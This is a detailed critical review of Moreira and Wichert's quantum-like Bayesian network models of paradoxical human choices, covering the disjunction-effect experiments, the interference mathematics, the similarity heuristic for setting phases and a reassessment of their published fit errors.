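# Catarina Moreira and Andreas Wichert's quantum-like Bayesian networks for modelling paradoxical human decisions

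## The sure-thing principle and the experiments that seem to violate it

Catarina Moreira and Andreas Wichert are computer scientists who worked together at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon. In *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making* (2016), they proposed a model of how people choose under uncertainty. The model replaces the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a standard tool for reasoning with probabilities, with complex numbers called amplitudes, so that different routes to a decision can reinforce or cancel each other. They call it "quantum-like" because it uses the mathematics of quantum probability without assuming quantum physical processes in the brain. They tested it on two experiments in which people seem to break a basic rule of rational choice.

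The statistician Leonard Savage set out the sure-thing principle in 1954. He imagined a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. The businessman decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. So he should buy now, without waiting for the election. In general, someone who prefers A to B if X happens, and also if X does not happen, should prefer A to B without knowing whether X will happen. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later spelled out that the principle applies only if the action does not affect the probability of the event. The businessman's argument would not hold if buying the property could change the election result.

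### The law of total probability and a network with two nodes

Savage's principle is about preferences. The law of total probability is a theorem about numbers, and much of the literature on these experiments runs the two together. Under the law, the probability of an event is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions. For two yes-or-no variables, Wichert, Moreira and Bruza (2020), in *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, write it as

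p(y) = p(y|x) p(x) + p(y|¬x) p(¬x),

where p(y|x) is the probability of y given x, and ¬x means that x does not happen. The two weights, p(x) and p(¬x), add up to one. An average of two numbers cannot fall outside them, so p(y) must lie somewhere from p(y|x) to p(y|¬x).

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are random variables, each with a table of probabilities given its parents (the nodes whose arrows point to it). Two nodes are enough here, with an arrow from the other player's move in a game to the participant's own move. The first node's table gives the probability that the other player defects. The second gives the participant's probability of defecting if the other player defects and if they don't. The participant's overall probability of defecting again follows from the law of total probability. One multiplies the probability of each move the other player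 can make by the participant's probability of defecting given that move, then adds the two products.

Larger networks work in the same way. In an example that Wichert and his co-authors take from Pearl, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house alarm, and the alarm can prompt a neighbour to call. The neighbour's table needs to include only the alarm, since a burglary or an earthquake affects the call only through it.

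### The two experiments

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran both of the original studies. The first uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff. In the example from Pothos and Busemeyer's *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory* (2009), a defector gets 10 instead of 5 if the other player defects, and 25 instead of 20 if the other player cooperates. Yet both players do better if both cooperate (20 each) than if both defect (10 each).

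In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had 80 participants play one-shot games of this kind, in which opponents could not retaliate later. Participants sometimes learned the other player's move before choosing. They defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know the other player's move.

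In the second study, which Tversky and Shafir (1992) reported in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, participants imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then said whether they would play again. In one version, 98 people answered three times, first supposing that they had won, then a week later that they had lost, and then after ten more days without knowing the result. The proportions who said they would play again were 69%, 59% and 36%. In a second version, three separate groups of 71 people each answered one of these questions, and the proportions were 69%, 57% and 38%. Moreira and Wichert print 0.69, 0.58 and 0.37, which match the midpoints of the two versions. Nobody in the original study risked any money. Pothos and Busemeyer describe the gamble as having real money at stake, but Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos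 (2020) correct this in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*.

Tversky and Shafir named the pattern the disjunction effect. People choose differently when they don't know an outcome than when they know it, whichever outcome it is.

### Two tests that are easy to confuse

Moreira and Wichert list a "classical probability" alongside the observed rates for each experiment. It is 0.905 for Shafir and Tversky's game and 0.635 for the gamble. Each value is the average of the rates for the two known outcomes, which assumes that people who do not know the outcome treat both as equally likely. The law of total probability allows any prior weighting of the two outcomes, so it only requires the rate for an unknown outcome to fall between the rates for the known ones.

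The difference matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where nobody told the participants how likely the other player was to defect. For a participant who puts that chance at q, the two-node network gives a defection rate of 0.84 + 0.13q, which ranges from 0.84 to 0.97. To reach the observed 0.63, q would have to be about −1.6, which is impossible for a probability. The original result therefore falls outside the range under every prior, and the comparison with 0.905, the value at q = 0.5, is unnecessary. The 50/50 weighting is better justified in the gamble, since the participants knew that the odds were even. Even there, a rate that differs from the average but stays within the range shows only that people did not use those odds, or did not use them as weights.

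The table shows the results of both tests for the studies that Moreira and Wichert collected. Besides the two original studies, these are Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Li and Taplin (2002), Busemeyer and colleagues (2006), Hristova and Grinberg (2010) and Croson (*The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, 1999), and gambling experiments by Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) and by Lambdin and Burdsal (2007). The table lists the known rates in the order "defected, cooperated" for the game and "won, lost" for the gamble.

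| Study | Known rates | Unknown rate | 50/50 average | Unknown rate against the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma (defecting)** | | | | |
| Shafir and Tversky | 0.97, 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.905 | 0.21 below |
| Croson | 0.67, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.02 below |
| Li and Taplin, mean of seven games | 0.82, 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.795 | 0.05 below |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 0.91, 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.875 | 0.18 below |
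| Hristova and Grinberg | 0.97, 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.950 | 0.05 below |
| **Two-stage gamble (playing again)** | | | | |
| Tversky and Shafir | 0.69, 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.635 | 0.21 below |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 0.72, 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.595 | inside |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.540 | 0.04 below |

Kühberger's result does not violate the sure-thing principle, although the printed "classical" figure of 0.595 makes it look as if it does. Lambdin and Burdsal's result falls outside the range by four points, in a sample of 55 people. Li and Taplin's figure is a mean over seven games, three of which show no violation.

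Croson's experiment does not really belong in the same columns, because her players never learned the other player's move. She asked some of them to guess it, and Moreira and Wichert enter the defection rates of those who guessed "defect" and "cooperate" as if the players had known. But a guess depends partly on the player, and people inclined to defect may be more likely to expect defection. There is also no reason to assume 50/50 weights, since the right weights are the shares of players who made each guess, and these are observable in this design. The experiment can show whether guessing changes behaviour. The defection rate among players who weren't asked to guess is two percentage points from the lower of the two rates among those who were.

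### What a low group rate can prove

Suppose that half of a population would play the second gamble only if they knew they had won the first, the other half only if they knew they had lost, and nobody would play without knowing the outcome. The group would then play at rates of 50% after a known win, 50% after a known loss and 0% when the outcome is unknown. This is a large disjunction effect, yet no individual has violated the sure-thing principle, because no individual wants to play in both cases. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) use this example in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. They argue that a low rate of play when the outcome is unknown does not violate that law either, because the law relates probabilities within a single distribution, and telling people the outcome creates a new one. A participant who won the first gamble has one probability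 of playing again if the experimenter reveals the win and another if the experimenter does not, and no axiom connects the two.

This argument seems mathematically correct, and it undercuts the usual description of these results, including Moreira and Wichert's. Broekaert and colleagues had already conceded part of it. They ask readers to take "violation of the law" as shorthand for the violation of a prediction, which they derive from the law plus the premise that people treat an unknown outcome like a weighted mixture of the known ones. That premise is a psychological hypothesis, and a two-node network built from the known rates includes it. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens exempt designs like Croson's from their argument because the experimenter reveals nothing in those designs.

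They also derive a test that does bear on the sure-thing principle. If 90% of people would act under one known outcome and 80% under the other, at least 70% would act under both, and the principle requires those people to act when the outcome is unknown too. In general, the rate when the outcome is unknown must be at least the sum of the two known rates minus one, and at most their sum. The original gamble passes easily, since 0.69 + 0.57 − 1 is 0.26 and the observed rate in the separate groups was 0.38. For Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimum is 0.81 and the observed rate was 0.63, so at least 18 in every 100 response patterns must have broken the principle. Busemeyer and colleagues' rates also fail, with a minimum of 0.75 against an observed 0.66. Hristova and Grinberg's fail by two points, which could easily be chance, and Li and Taplin's average passes.

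In the gamble, 26 of Tversky and Shafir's 98 participants would play again after a win and after a loss but not when the result was unknown, and another 4 would refuse after either result but play when it was unknown. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens count these 30 as violators. Broekaert and colleagues object that a single answer is a noisy draw from a person's tendency to gamble, so one inconsistent set of three answers establishes little. The published figures support this objection. If everybody had answered each question independently at the group rates, the share of "play, play, stop" would be 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 0.26, and the observed share was 0.27. The other seven patterns match just as closely, so the individual data add almost nothing to the three averages.

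### Later replications

Replications of the gamble have found a weaker effect or none. Kühberger and colleagues tried it with stakes equivalent to the original ones and with lower stakes, with separate groups and with the same people throughout, and once with real money. They found no significant effect in any version. Lambdin and Burdsal replied that only people who would play after both a win and a loss can test the principle, and that Kühberger's data might show an effect if analysed this way. Their measure is sensible, but it shows a smaller effect in the later studies than in the original. Among people who accepted in both known cases, 65% refused in the unknown case in the original study. The share was about 42% in Lambdin and Burdsal's study, 24% in Kühberger's and 18% or less in Broekaert's, calculated from the choice patterns that Broekaert and colleagues tabulate.

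Ziano and colleagues (2021) ran close replications of Tversky and Shafir's problems with 890 online participants. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-research network, lists the result as mixed in its entry for *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. A problem about paying to postpone a decision until an uncertain outcome is known replicated with a slightly larger effect than the original. The gamble did not replicate; its effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

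Broekaert and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 1,119 complete records, of which 822 passed the attention checks. They varied the stakes and the order of the questions. When people answered the known-outcome questions first, the rate of playing with the outcome unknown lay between the rates after a known win and a known loss. When they answered the unknown-outcome questions first, it rose above both known rates, which is the opposite of the disjunction effect, and the deviation was highly significant. Summing the published response patterns at the original stakes gives rates of 0.60 after a win, 0.73 after a loss and 0.67 when the outcome was unknown if the known-outcome questions came first, and 0.58, 0.65 and 0.70 if they came second. Participants were also more likely to play after a loss than after a win, the reverse of what earlier studies found.

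An effect similar to the classic one appeared among the more risk-averse half of the known-first group (those who had turned down at least one of ten single gambles), but it was marginal, with a p-value of 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for ties.

A reliable drop in the two-stage gamble therefore looks doubtful, and when people's choices fall outside the range, the direction depends on the order of the questions. There is stronger evidence for the Prisoner's Dilemma effect. Several groups have found it, but only Busemeyer and colleagues found it at close to its original size (0.18 below the range, compared with 0.21 originally). The gap was 0.05 or less in the other studies, and the effect did not appear under every payoff scheme in Li and Taplin's games.

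### Why people might choose this way

Tversky and Shafir explain this behaviour by the reasons people have for playing again. A person who has won $200 can afford to risk some of it, and a person who has lost $100 has a chance to win it back, but someone who does not know the result has neither reason clearly in mind. People would find that they prefer to play either way if they worked through both cases, but they are often reluctant to do so. Shafir and Tversky call this nonconsequential reasoning, meaning that people do not follow each branch of the decision tree to its consequences. In support, Tversky and Shafir report that people satisfy the principle once they are aware of their preferences under each outcome.

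For the Prisoner's Dilemma they add quasi-magical thinking. While the other player's move is unknown, people may act as though their own cooperation could help bring about the other's, even if they would not defend that belief when asked. Once they know the move, they can no longer hope to influence it. A player who sincerely held the belief would not be violating Savage's principle, because its proviso would cover that case.

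Tversky and Shafir also offered a formal version of their explanation for the gamble, based on prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and losses weigh more heavily. After a known win, the choice is between keeping $200 and an even chance of $400 or $100. After a known loss, it is between staying $100 down and an even chance of being $100 up or $200 down. When the result is unknown, they supposed, people ignore the first gamble and see only an even chance to gain $200 or lose $100. With the parameters most often used for the theory (an exponent of 0.88, and losses counting 2.25 times as much as gains), playing is worth about 20 units of value more than stopping after a win and 39 more after a loss, but 12 less when the result is unknown. These values reproduce the original pattern without quantum mathematics.

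Broekaert and colleagues reject this account for their own data because it implies that people should become more willing to play as the stakes rise, whereas their participants became less willing. It also does not allow the rate of play when the outcome is unknown to exceed both rates when the outcome is known. The informal explanation also fits these data poorly. It implies that people who lack a clear reason to play should hold back, but the participants who saw the unknown-outcome questions first were, if anything, more willing to play.

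## How interference enters a Bayesian network

Moreira and Wichert's network replaces a probability p with an amplitude, √p·e^(iφ), which can be pictured as an arrow. The arrow's length is √p, and its direction is the angle φ in radians (π radians is half a turn). Born's rule, from quantum mechanics, recovers the probability by squaring the length, so the direction of a single amplitude has no effect on the result. Direction matters only when two amplitudes are added, and the angle between them is the phase, θ.

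### Adding before squaring

Suppose that two routes lead to the same result, with probabilities p1 and p2. Classical probability theory adds the two numbers. The quantum rule adds the amplitudes first and squares the length of the sum afterwards. To square the length of a complex number, one multiplies it by its conjugate, which is the same number with the sign of its angle reversed:

|√p1 + √p2·e^(iθ)|² = (√p1 + √p2·e^(iθ))(√p1 + √p2·e^(−iθ)) = p1 + p2 + 2√(p1·p2)·cos θ.

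The cross terms in the product are √(p1·p2)·e^(iθ) and √(p1·p2)·e^(−iθ). Since e^(iθ) + e^(−iθ) = 2 cos θ, they add up to the last term on the right, which is the interference term. It is positive when θ is below π/2, and the arrows reinforce each other. It is negative when θ is between π/2 and π. At θ = π/2 it is zero, and the total equals the classical sum. At θ = π the arrows point in opposite directions, and two of equal length cancel completely.

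Wichert and colleagues introduce interference with the two-slit experiment, in which a gun fires electrons at a screen with two narrow slits. With detectors at the slits, the probability that an electron lands at a given point behind the screen is the sum of the probabilities for the two slits. Without detectors, the amplitudes add instead, and the probability is higher than that sum at some points and lower at others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's two possible moves correspond to the slits, and telling the participant the move corresponds to switching on the detectors.

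The analogy is imperfect because electrons missing from one place on the plate land elsewhere on it, so the total probability stays at one. In a choice between two answers, cancellation can reduce the probability of both at once, and the model then needs a further step to bring the total back to one.

### The rule for the whole network

To find the probability of each answer to a question, one proceeds as follows:

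1. For each answer, list every combination of values that the unobserved variables could take.
2. Multiply the amplitudes from the tables along each combination.
3. Add the products for that answer and square the length of the sum, which gives the answer's score.
4. Divide each score by the total of the scores for all answers.

In Moreira and Wichert's notation, with the observed values written as e and the unobserved ones as y, this is

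Pr(x | e) = α · |Σ_y Π_i ψ(x_i | parents of x_i)|²,

where ψ stands for an amplitude and α is one divided by the total score. A classical network follows the same steps with probabilities and does no squaring. If the participant knows the other player's move, only one combination remains and there is nothing to interfere. The model then returns the rate in the table, so it reproduces both known conditions by construction, and the phase affects only the unknown one.

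Interference alone cannot produce the cooperation rate observed in Shafir and Tversky's game, so the model relies heavily on the division in step 4. Participants who did not know the other player's move cooperated 37% of the time. If the other player is equally likely to make either move, the routes to defecting have probabilities 0.485 and 0.42, and the routes to cooperating have probabilities 0.015 and 0.08. Before the division, the highest possible score for cooperating, at θ = 0, is 0.095 + 0.069, or 0.164.

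The mathematician Andrei Khrennikov's quantum-like approach deals with such cases by replacing cos θ with a number that can exceed one, and here that number would have to be about 4. Moreira and Wichert (2014), in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks*, argue that this is unnecessary because Bayesian networks always normalise their results. Bayesian networks do normalise, but dividing by the total can completely change the answer in the quantum-like network, while it has no effect in a classical network with nothing observed, where the scores already add up to one.

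### What the phase does to Shafir and Tversky's figures

The table applies the rule to their known rates of 0.97 and 0.84, with an even prior and the same phase for both answers, which is the usual assumption.

| Phase θ (radians) | Score for defecting | Score for cooperating | Probability of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.808 | 0.164 | 0.917 |
| π/2 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| 2.5 | 0.182 | 0.039 | 0.822 |
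| 2.8151 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.630 |
| 3.0 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.301 |
| π | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.083 |

The probability of defecting equals its classical value of 0.905 when the phase is π/2, and the observed 0.63 when the phase is 2.8151, which Moreira and Wichert also give as the phase for a perfect fit. At 2.8151, the scores for cooperating and defecting add up to only 0.079, so dividing by their sum multiplies each by about 12.6. The score for cooperating is two thirds lower than its classical value, but cooperation still becomes more likely because the score for defecting is 94% lower.

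Near θ = π, the probability is a ratio of two small remainders, so it is extremely sensitive to θ. Moving θ from 0 to π/2 changes the probability by about one percentage point. Moving θ from 2.8151 to 3.0 radians (less than 11 degrees) more than halves it.

The prediction is even more sensitive to the phase in Li and Taplin's second game. Players defected at rates of 0.80 and 0.767 when they knew the other player's move, and 0.63 when they did not. A perfect fit requires a phase of 3.0758, and Moreira and Wichert's method gave 3.0436. This difference of 0.0322 radians, under two degrees, moved the prediction to 0.70, a fit error of 11.28% relative to the observed probability. With these rates, every phase from 0 to 2.8 gives a probability between 0.776 and 0.784, but the probability drops to 0.22 as the phase increases from 2.8 to π.

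Moreira and Wichert relate this sensitivity to deterministic chaos, in which small differences in starting conditions lead to widely different outcomes, and suggest that it reflects how hard human decisions are to predict. The comparison seems misplaced, because differences in a chaotic system grow over time and this model does not include time. The sensitivity comes from dividing by a total close to zero, and would occur however people behaved. Wichert and colleagues later attribute the problem to the normalisation and propose the "law of balance" to replace it.

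### What full cancellation does

A short derivation shows where the model ends up at θ = π. Let a and b be the known rates, with an even prior. The score for defecting is then (√a − √b)²/2, and the score for cooperating is (√(1−a) − √(1−b))²/2. Write P = √a + √b and N = √(1−a) + √(1−b). Since (√a − √b)(√a + √b) = a − b, the first difference equals (a − b)/P, and the second has size |a − b|/N. The factor (a − b)² appears in both scores and drops out when one divides by their total. What remains is

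probability of defecting at θ = π: N²/(P² + N²).

For Shafir and Tversky's rates this gives 0.083. When a and b are close, P² is roughly 4a and N² is roughly 4(1 − a), so the result is roughly one minus the classical probability. If nearly everyone defects when told the other player's move, whichever it is, then with full cancellation the model predicts that nearly everyone cooperates when not told. This happens for a purely arithmetical reason. The defection rates, 0.97 and 0.84, are similar in relative terms, so their amplitudes nearly cancel, while the cooperation rates, 0.03 and 0.16, are very different and leave a larger remainder. It is hard to see what psychological process this could correspond to.

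The sensitivity in Li and Taplin's game also arises because the rates are close. If a and b were exactly equal, both scores would shrink in the same proportion, so the phase would have no effect until θ = π, where both scores would be zero and the probability undefined. When the rates are nearly equal, almost all of the phase's effect occurs in a narrow range just below π.

### Results that no phase can reproduce

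At θ = 0 the same algebra gives P²/(P² + N²), which always lies between a and b. All other phases give values between this number and one minus it, so the reachable range is symmetric around 0.5. The range is wide when most people give the same answer under both known conditions, and narrow when the two rates average close to 0.5.

For Shafir and Tversky's game the range runs from 0.083 to 0.917. A free phase could have matched almost any defection rate in that experiment, so matching 0.63 is no evidence for the model. Other results lie outside the range:

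| Data | Known or guessed rates | Reachable range | Observed when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croson, first game | 0.17, 0.68 | 0.412 to 0.588 | 0.225 |
| Croson, second game | 0.47, 0.65 | 0.439 to 0.561 | 0.375 |
| Croson, average | 0.67, 0.32 | 0.495 to 0.505 | 0.30 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.459 to 0.541 | 0.41 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown questions first | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.385 to 0.615 | 0.70 |

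Moreira and Wichert report finding no phase that fits Croson's results. The smallest possible fit errors for the three rows are 83%, 17% and 65%, although the paper prints these figures against the wrong rows. In Croson's averaged data, the rates for one answer nearly mirror the rates for the other, so interference shrinks or enlarges both scores almost equally and the division always gives about a half.

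For Lambdin and Burdsal's gamble, Moreira and Wichert give 0.4593 as the lowest value their model can produce, 12% above the observed 0.41. But a comparison table in the same paper lists a prediction of 0.4085 for this study, with a fit error of 0.4%. No shared phase can produce that prediction from the study's rates. It matches the value at θ = π for the averaged gamble data (0.68 and 0.50) to four decimals, so it probably comes from the wrong row.

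The last row of the table is a more serious difficulty because the observed rate is above both known rates. If both known rates are above a half, reinforcement can't raise the result above the higher of them, so the model with a shared phase and even odds cannot produce this pattern.

These limits apply only when both answers have the same phase. With a separate phase for each answer, the model could easily reach Croson's 0.30 or Lambdin and Burdsal's 0.41, but it would then be using two adjustable numbers to fit one observation.

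### From particle physics to burglar alarms

Networks of amplitudes began in physics. In *Quantum Bayesian Nets*, Tucci (1995) put complex amplitudes in a network's tables and used it to calculate how a single particle passes through two or three Stern-Gerlach magnets, which separate particles by spin. He noted that one classical network generates a family of quantum ones, because each table entry can become its square root times any phase factor. Moreira and Wichert object that he gave no method for choosing among them. In his examples, the arrangement of the magnets fixes the amplitudes, but a method is needed when the network describes people, because there is no apparatus to measure.

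Tucci also required the squared sums at the network's final nodes to add up to one. With a single phase shared by both answers, the two-node decision network meets this condition only when the interference is zero. At the phase that fits Shafir and Tversky's result, the total is 0.079. Moreira and Wichert's model drops the requirement and instead divides each squared sum by their total, a considerable departure from the physics.

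Leifer and Poulin, in *Quantum Graphical Models and Belief Propagation* (2007), raise a different problem with Tucci's networks. Each node needs a fixed set of basic states, and the network's factorisation may not hold if a different set is chosen. Leifer and Poulin built their own networks from quantum counterparts of joint and conditional probabilities. Moreira and Wichert reject that approach for modelling decisions because it produces no interference between unobserved variables.

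Their 2014 paper illustrates this with the two-stage gamble, using average known rates of 0.68 and 0.50. They first applied the partial trace, the standard quantum operation for leaving out an unobserved part of a system, and obtained the classical value, 0.59. They then added an interference term taken from earlier work in psychology and tuned the phase to 3.09 radians to match the observed average of 0.42. Interference is thus an extra assumption and does not follow from writing the network in quantum terms. They say that quantum probabilities can be lower or much higher than the classical value, but in this example the maximum is 0.5915.

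Moreira and Wichert then tested two well-known textbook networks, one of them a version of Pearl's burglar alarm network with two neighbours, John and Mary. For each question they tried phases from 0 to 2π in steps of 0.1 radians and kept those that made the probabilities highest. With nothing observed, the probability of a burglary rose from 0.020 in the classical network to 0.118 in the quantum-like one, and that of the alarm rose from 0.035 to 0.176. If John called, the probability of a burglary rose from 0.216 to 0.838. If the alarm was known to have sounded, the probability of a burglary stayed at the classical 0.548, because the neighbours' calls then multiply the scores for "burglary" and "no burglary" by the same factor, provided the phases are the same, and dividing each score by their sum cancels it.

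Moreira and Wichert conclude that the quantum network represents the links between the variables more realistically. However, they had no record of actual burglaries to compare it with, and they had selected the phases to raise the probabilities. Their tables also contain evidence against this conclusion. In the quantum network, Mary's call alone makes a burglary 99.98% likely and John's alone makes it 83.8% likely, but both calls together make it only 66.3% likely. In the classical network, the second call raises the probability, as one would expect, from 39.2% for Mary alone or 21.6% for John alone to 53.6% for both.

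The other test used a lung cancer network adapted from Pearl. With nothing observed, the quantum probabilities again tended to exceed the classical ones, and the probability of cancer increased most. Moreira and Wichert attribute this largest increase to the cancer node's central position, but the phases were again chosen by searching for the maximum probability, and there were no patient outcomes to check the results against.

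In these larger networks, every complete assignment of values to the variables is a separate route with its own phase. N yes-or-no variables have 2^N assignments, so the number of phases grows exponentially if each one is treated as free. In the alarm network, a question about one variable leaves eight combinations of the other three, so Moreira and Wichert list eight phases for each question. Those eight routes form 28 pairs, each with its own interference term. Tucci's construction attaches phases to the entries in the tables instead, and the number of entries grows far more slowly if each node has only a few parents.

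### What "quantum-like" commits the authors to

The papers differ in how literally they treat beliefs as waves. In the 2014 paper, Moreira and Wichert describe beliefs as waves that are all present in the mind at once and can collide before a person decides. In the 2016 paper, they more modestly call the network a statistical model for estimating the effects of inference, and present it as simpler than earlier quantum models of decision making.

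In the 2020 paper, Wichert and colleagues go further. They cite physics research on entanglement in large collections of atoms and suggest that a wave function could be present at everyday scales, including in human cognition. Their calculations do not depend on this. Neither evidence of quantum effects in large physical systems nor a set of response rates that fits a cosine formula can show that quantum effects influence a choice between two gambles.

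Moreira and Wichert also distinguish an "unknown" event, to which they apply the classical law of total probability, from "ignorance", where the person cannot obtain the information and the quantum-like rule applies. Their example of an unknown event is a two-slit experiment in which detectors record the electron's path but nobody has told us the reading. Participants in Tversky and Shafir's experiment imagine that the first gamble is already over and that they have not heard the result. This looks much like an unknown event, so by Moreira and Wichert's distinction the classical law should arguably apply.

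## How the model chooses the phase, and how well it predicts

A phase chosen to match an observed rate cannot predict that rate, because one has to know the rate to find the phase. Moreira and Wichert criticize most earlier quantum models of decision making for this reason. They instead use the similarity heuristic, which computes the phase from the rates in the two known conditions.

### The similarity heuristic

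The rule arranges the four joint probabilities of the two-node network as two vectors, one for each answer. Vector a holds the probabilities of the two routes to defecting, and vector b those of the two routes to cooperating. Their difference, c = a − b, completes a triangle. The law of cosines then gives its angles: θA between b and c, θB between a and c, and θC between a and b. The ratio

φ = (θC − θB)/θA

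determines the phase:

- If φ is below 0, θ = π.
- If φ is above 0.2, θ = π − θC/2.
- Otherwise, θ = π − θC.

Moreira and Wichert work through an example using averages from five Prisoner's Dilemma studies, where the defection rates are 0.87 and 0.74 when the other player's choice is known. With an even prior, a is (0.435, 0.370) and b is (0.065, 0.130). The angles are θA = 2.6102, θB = 0.1294 and θC = 0.4023, so φ is 0.1046 and θ is π − 0.4023, or 2.7393. The scores for defecting and cooperating are then 0.0667 and 0.0258, and dividing the defection score by their total gives a defection rate of 0.72. The observed rate was 0.64, so the fit error is 12.6%.

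The justification for these formulas is weak. Moreira and Wichert reason that violations of the sure-thing principle lower the probability, so the interference has to be destructive. They then use the fact that the angles of a triangle add up to π to express a destructive phase in terms of θC. They add that the phase in quantum mechanics comes from an inner product between two states, and that inner products also measure similarity. But their vectors contain probabilities instead of amplitudes, and the analogy does not justify subtracting the angle from π, or sometimes halving it first.

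The geometry has two consequences that the paper does not state. First, probabilities are never negative, so θC is at most π/2 and θ is never below π/2. The rule therefore always produces cancellation or, at the limit, no interference, and it can't predict the opposite effect in an experiment. Second, the larger angle of a triangle faces the longer side, so φ is negative exactly when c is shorter than b, which is the case in all three gambling studies and none of the Prisoner's Dilemma studies. The phase for the gambles is therefore π, and the prediction is roughly one minus the classical probability.

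### Synchronicity and photographs of faces

Before this rule, Moreira and Wichert (2015) had treated the phase as a kind of similarity in *The Synchronicity Principle under Quantum Probabilistic Inferences*. They took the idea from Carl Jung's notion of synchronicity, a meaningful coincidence between events that do not cause each other, and linked variables that share a concept. In a lung cancer network, they paired coughing with shortness of breath, as symptoms, and pollution with smoking, as forms of environmental destruction. When nothing was observed, interference raised the probability of smoking and lowered that of pollution. They concluded, again without patient data, that pollution and smoking should not count as synchronised in that case.

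Moreira and Wichert also tested the method on an experiment by Busemeyer, Wang and Lambert-Mogiliansky (2009), in which participants saw pictures of faces and chose whether to attack or withdraw. Some participants first categorised each face as good or bad. They attacked narrow faces 43% of the time after answering "good" and 63% after "bad", or 59% overall. Participants who didn't categorise the faces attacked narrow ones 69% of the time, more often than the others did after either answer. For wide faces, the overall attack rate was 39% with or without categorisation.

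The synchronicity method had an error of 3.72% here, against 7.25% for Busemeyer's quantum dynamical model, which describes how beliefs change over time. Moreira and Wichert say the difference is not statistically significant. They acknowledge that an experiment with so few variables cannot show the effect of synchronicity.

Moreira and Wichert made a second attempt at the same data in *Exploring the relations between Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks and decision-making tasks* (2016), this time computing the phase from the photographs. They turned each picture into a list of black and white pixels and measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of pictures. Pixel values are never negative, so these cosines lie between 0 and 1 and would produce constructive interference. Moreira and Wichert needed destructive interference, so they rescaled the cosines to lie between −1 and 0.

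The model predicted an attack rate of 0.65 for narrow faces, which is closer to the observed 0.69 than the classical prediction of 0.59. For wide faces it predicted 0.35, while the classical prediction matched the observed 0.39 exactly. The pictures probably contributed little to the model's predictions. Moreira and Wichert did not know which faces counted as good or bad in the experiment, so they assigned the labels at random in fixed proportions and averaged over 100 assignments. Any difference between "good" and "bad" narrow faces was therefore due to chance.

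### The published scores

The main comparison is with Yukalov and Sornette's quantum prospect decision theory, which fixes the size of the interference at 0.25. They get this number by averaging 0, the value with no interference, and 0.5, the mean if every size from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two answers receive interference of opposite sign, so their probabilities still add up to one. In these experiments the theory subtracts 0.25 from the classical prediction.

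The table gives the predictions for the unknown condition, with fit errors relative to the observed probability.

| Study | Observed | Classical, 50/50 | Quantum prospect decision theory | Similarity heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 0.63 | 0.905 | 0.655 | 0.641 |
| Li and Taplin, mean | 0.72 | 0.795 | 0.545 | 0.712 |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.800 |
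| Hristova and Grinberg | 0.88 | 0.950 | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Tversky and Shafir | 0.37 | 0.635 | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.595 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.41 | 0.540 | 0.290 | 0.459 (printed as 0.4085) |
| **Average fit error** | | 31.7% | 16.5% | 8.0% (published as 6.3%) |

Moreira and Wichert report average errors of 6.3% for their model and 16.5% for quantum prospect decision theory. Their model's largest error is 21%, for Busemeyer and colleagues' game. The classical prediction, which they do not score, has an average error of 31.7%, so both quantum models improve on it considerably.

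The published average error of 6.3% is too low because it relies on the mistaken value of 0.4085 for Lambdin and Burdsal. The heuristic sets θ to π for that study, which gives 0.459 and raises the average error to 8.0%.

The results for Li and Taplin's seven separate games are less favourable. The average error is 6.4% for the similarity heuristic, 10.8% for the classical prediction and 24.2% for quantum prospect decision theory. In the four games that violate the sure-thing principle, the heuristic's average error is 5.4%, compared with 17.4% for the classical prediction. In the other three, the heuristic's is 7.8%, compared with 2.1%. Moreira and Wichert conclude that their model works best where a violation exists. This seriously limits its use for prediction, because nobody knows in advance which games will show a violation.

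### Is the model predictive?

Moreira and Wichert call the model predictive because one can apply it to an experiment without knowing the result. However, they also say they chose the heuristic's thresholds by looking at data from these same experiments. The scores therefore measure how well the heuristic fits results they had already seen. Wichert and colleagues later concede this, describing the heuristic as a function learned for the specific problem of disjunction effects.

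Moreira and Wichert anticipate the objection that they use two of the three observed rates as inputs and a free parameter to match the third. They reply that their method is "nonparametric" and that the phase comes from algebra. They add that Yukalov and Sornette also studied the experiments before settling on a fixed interference term, and that a heuristic may sometimes fail as long as it usually works. They don't tune the phase separately for each experiment, but their heuristic has three formulas and two thresholds, which is a lot of freedom for seven results.

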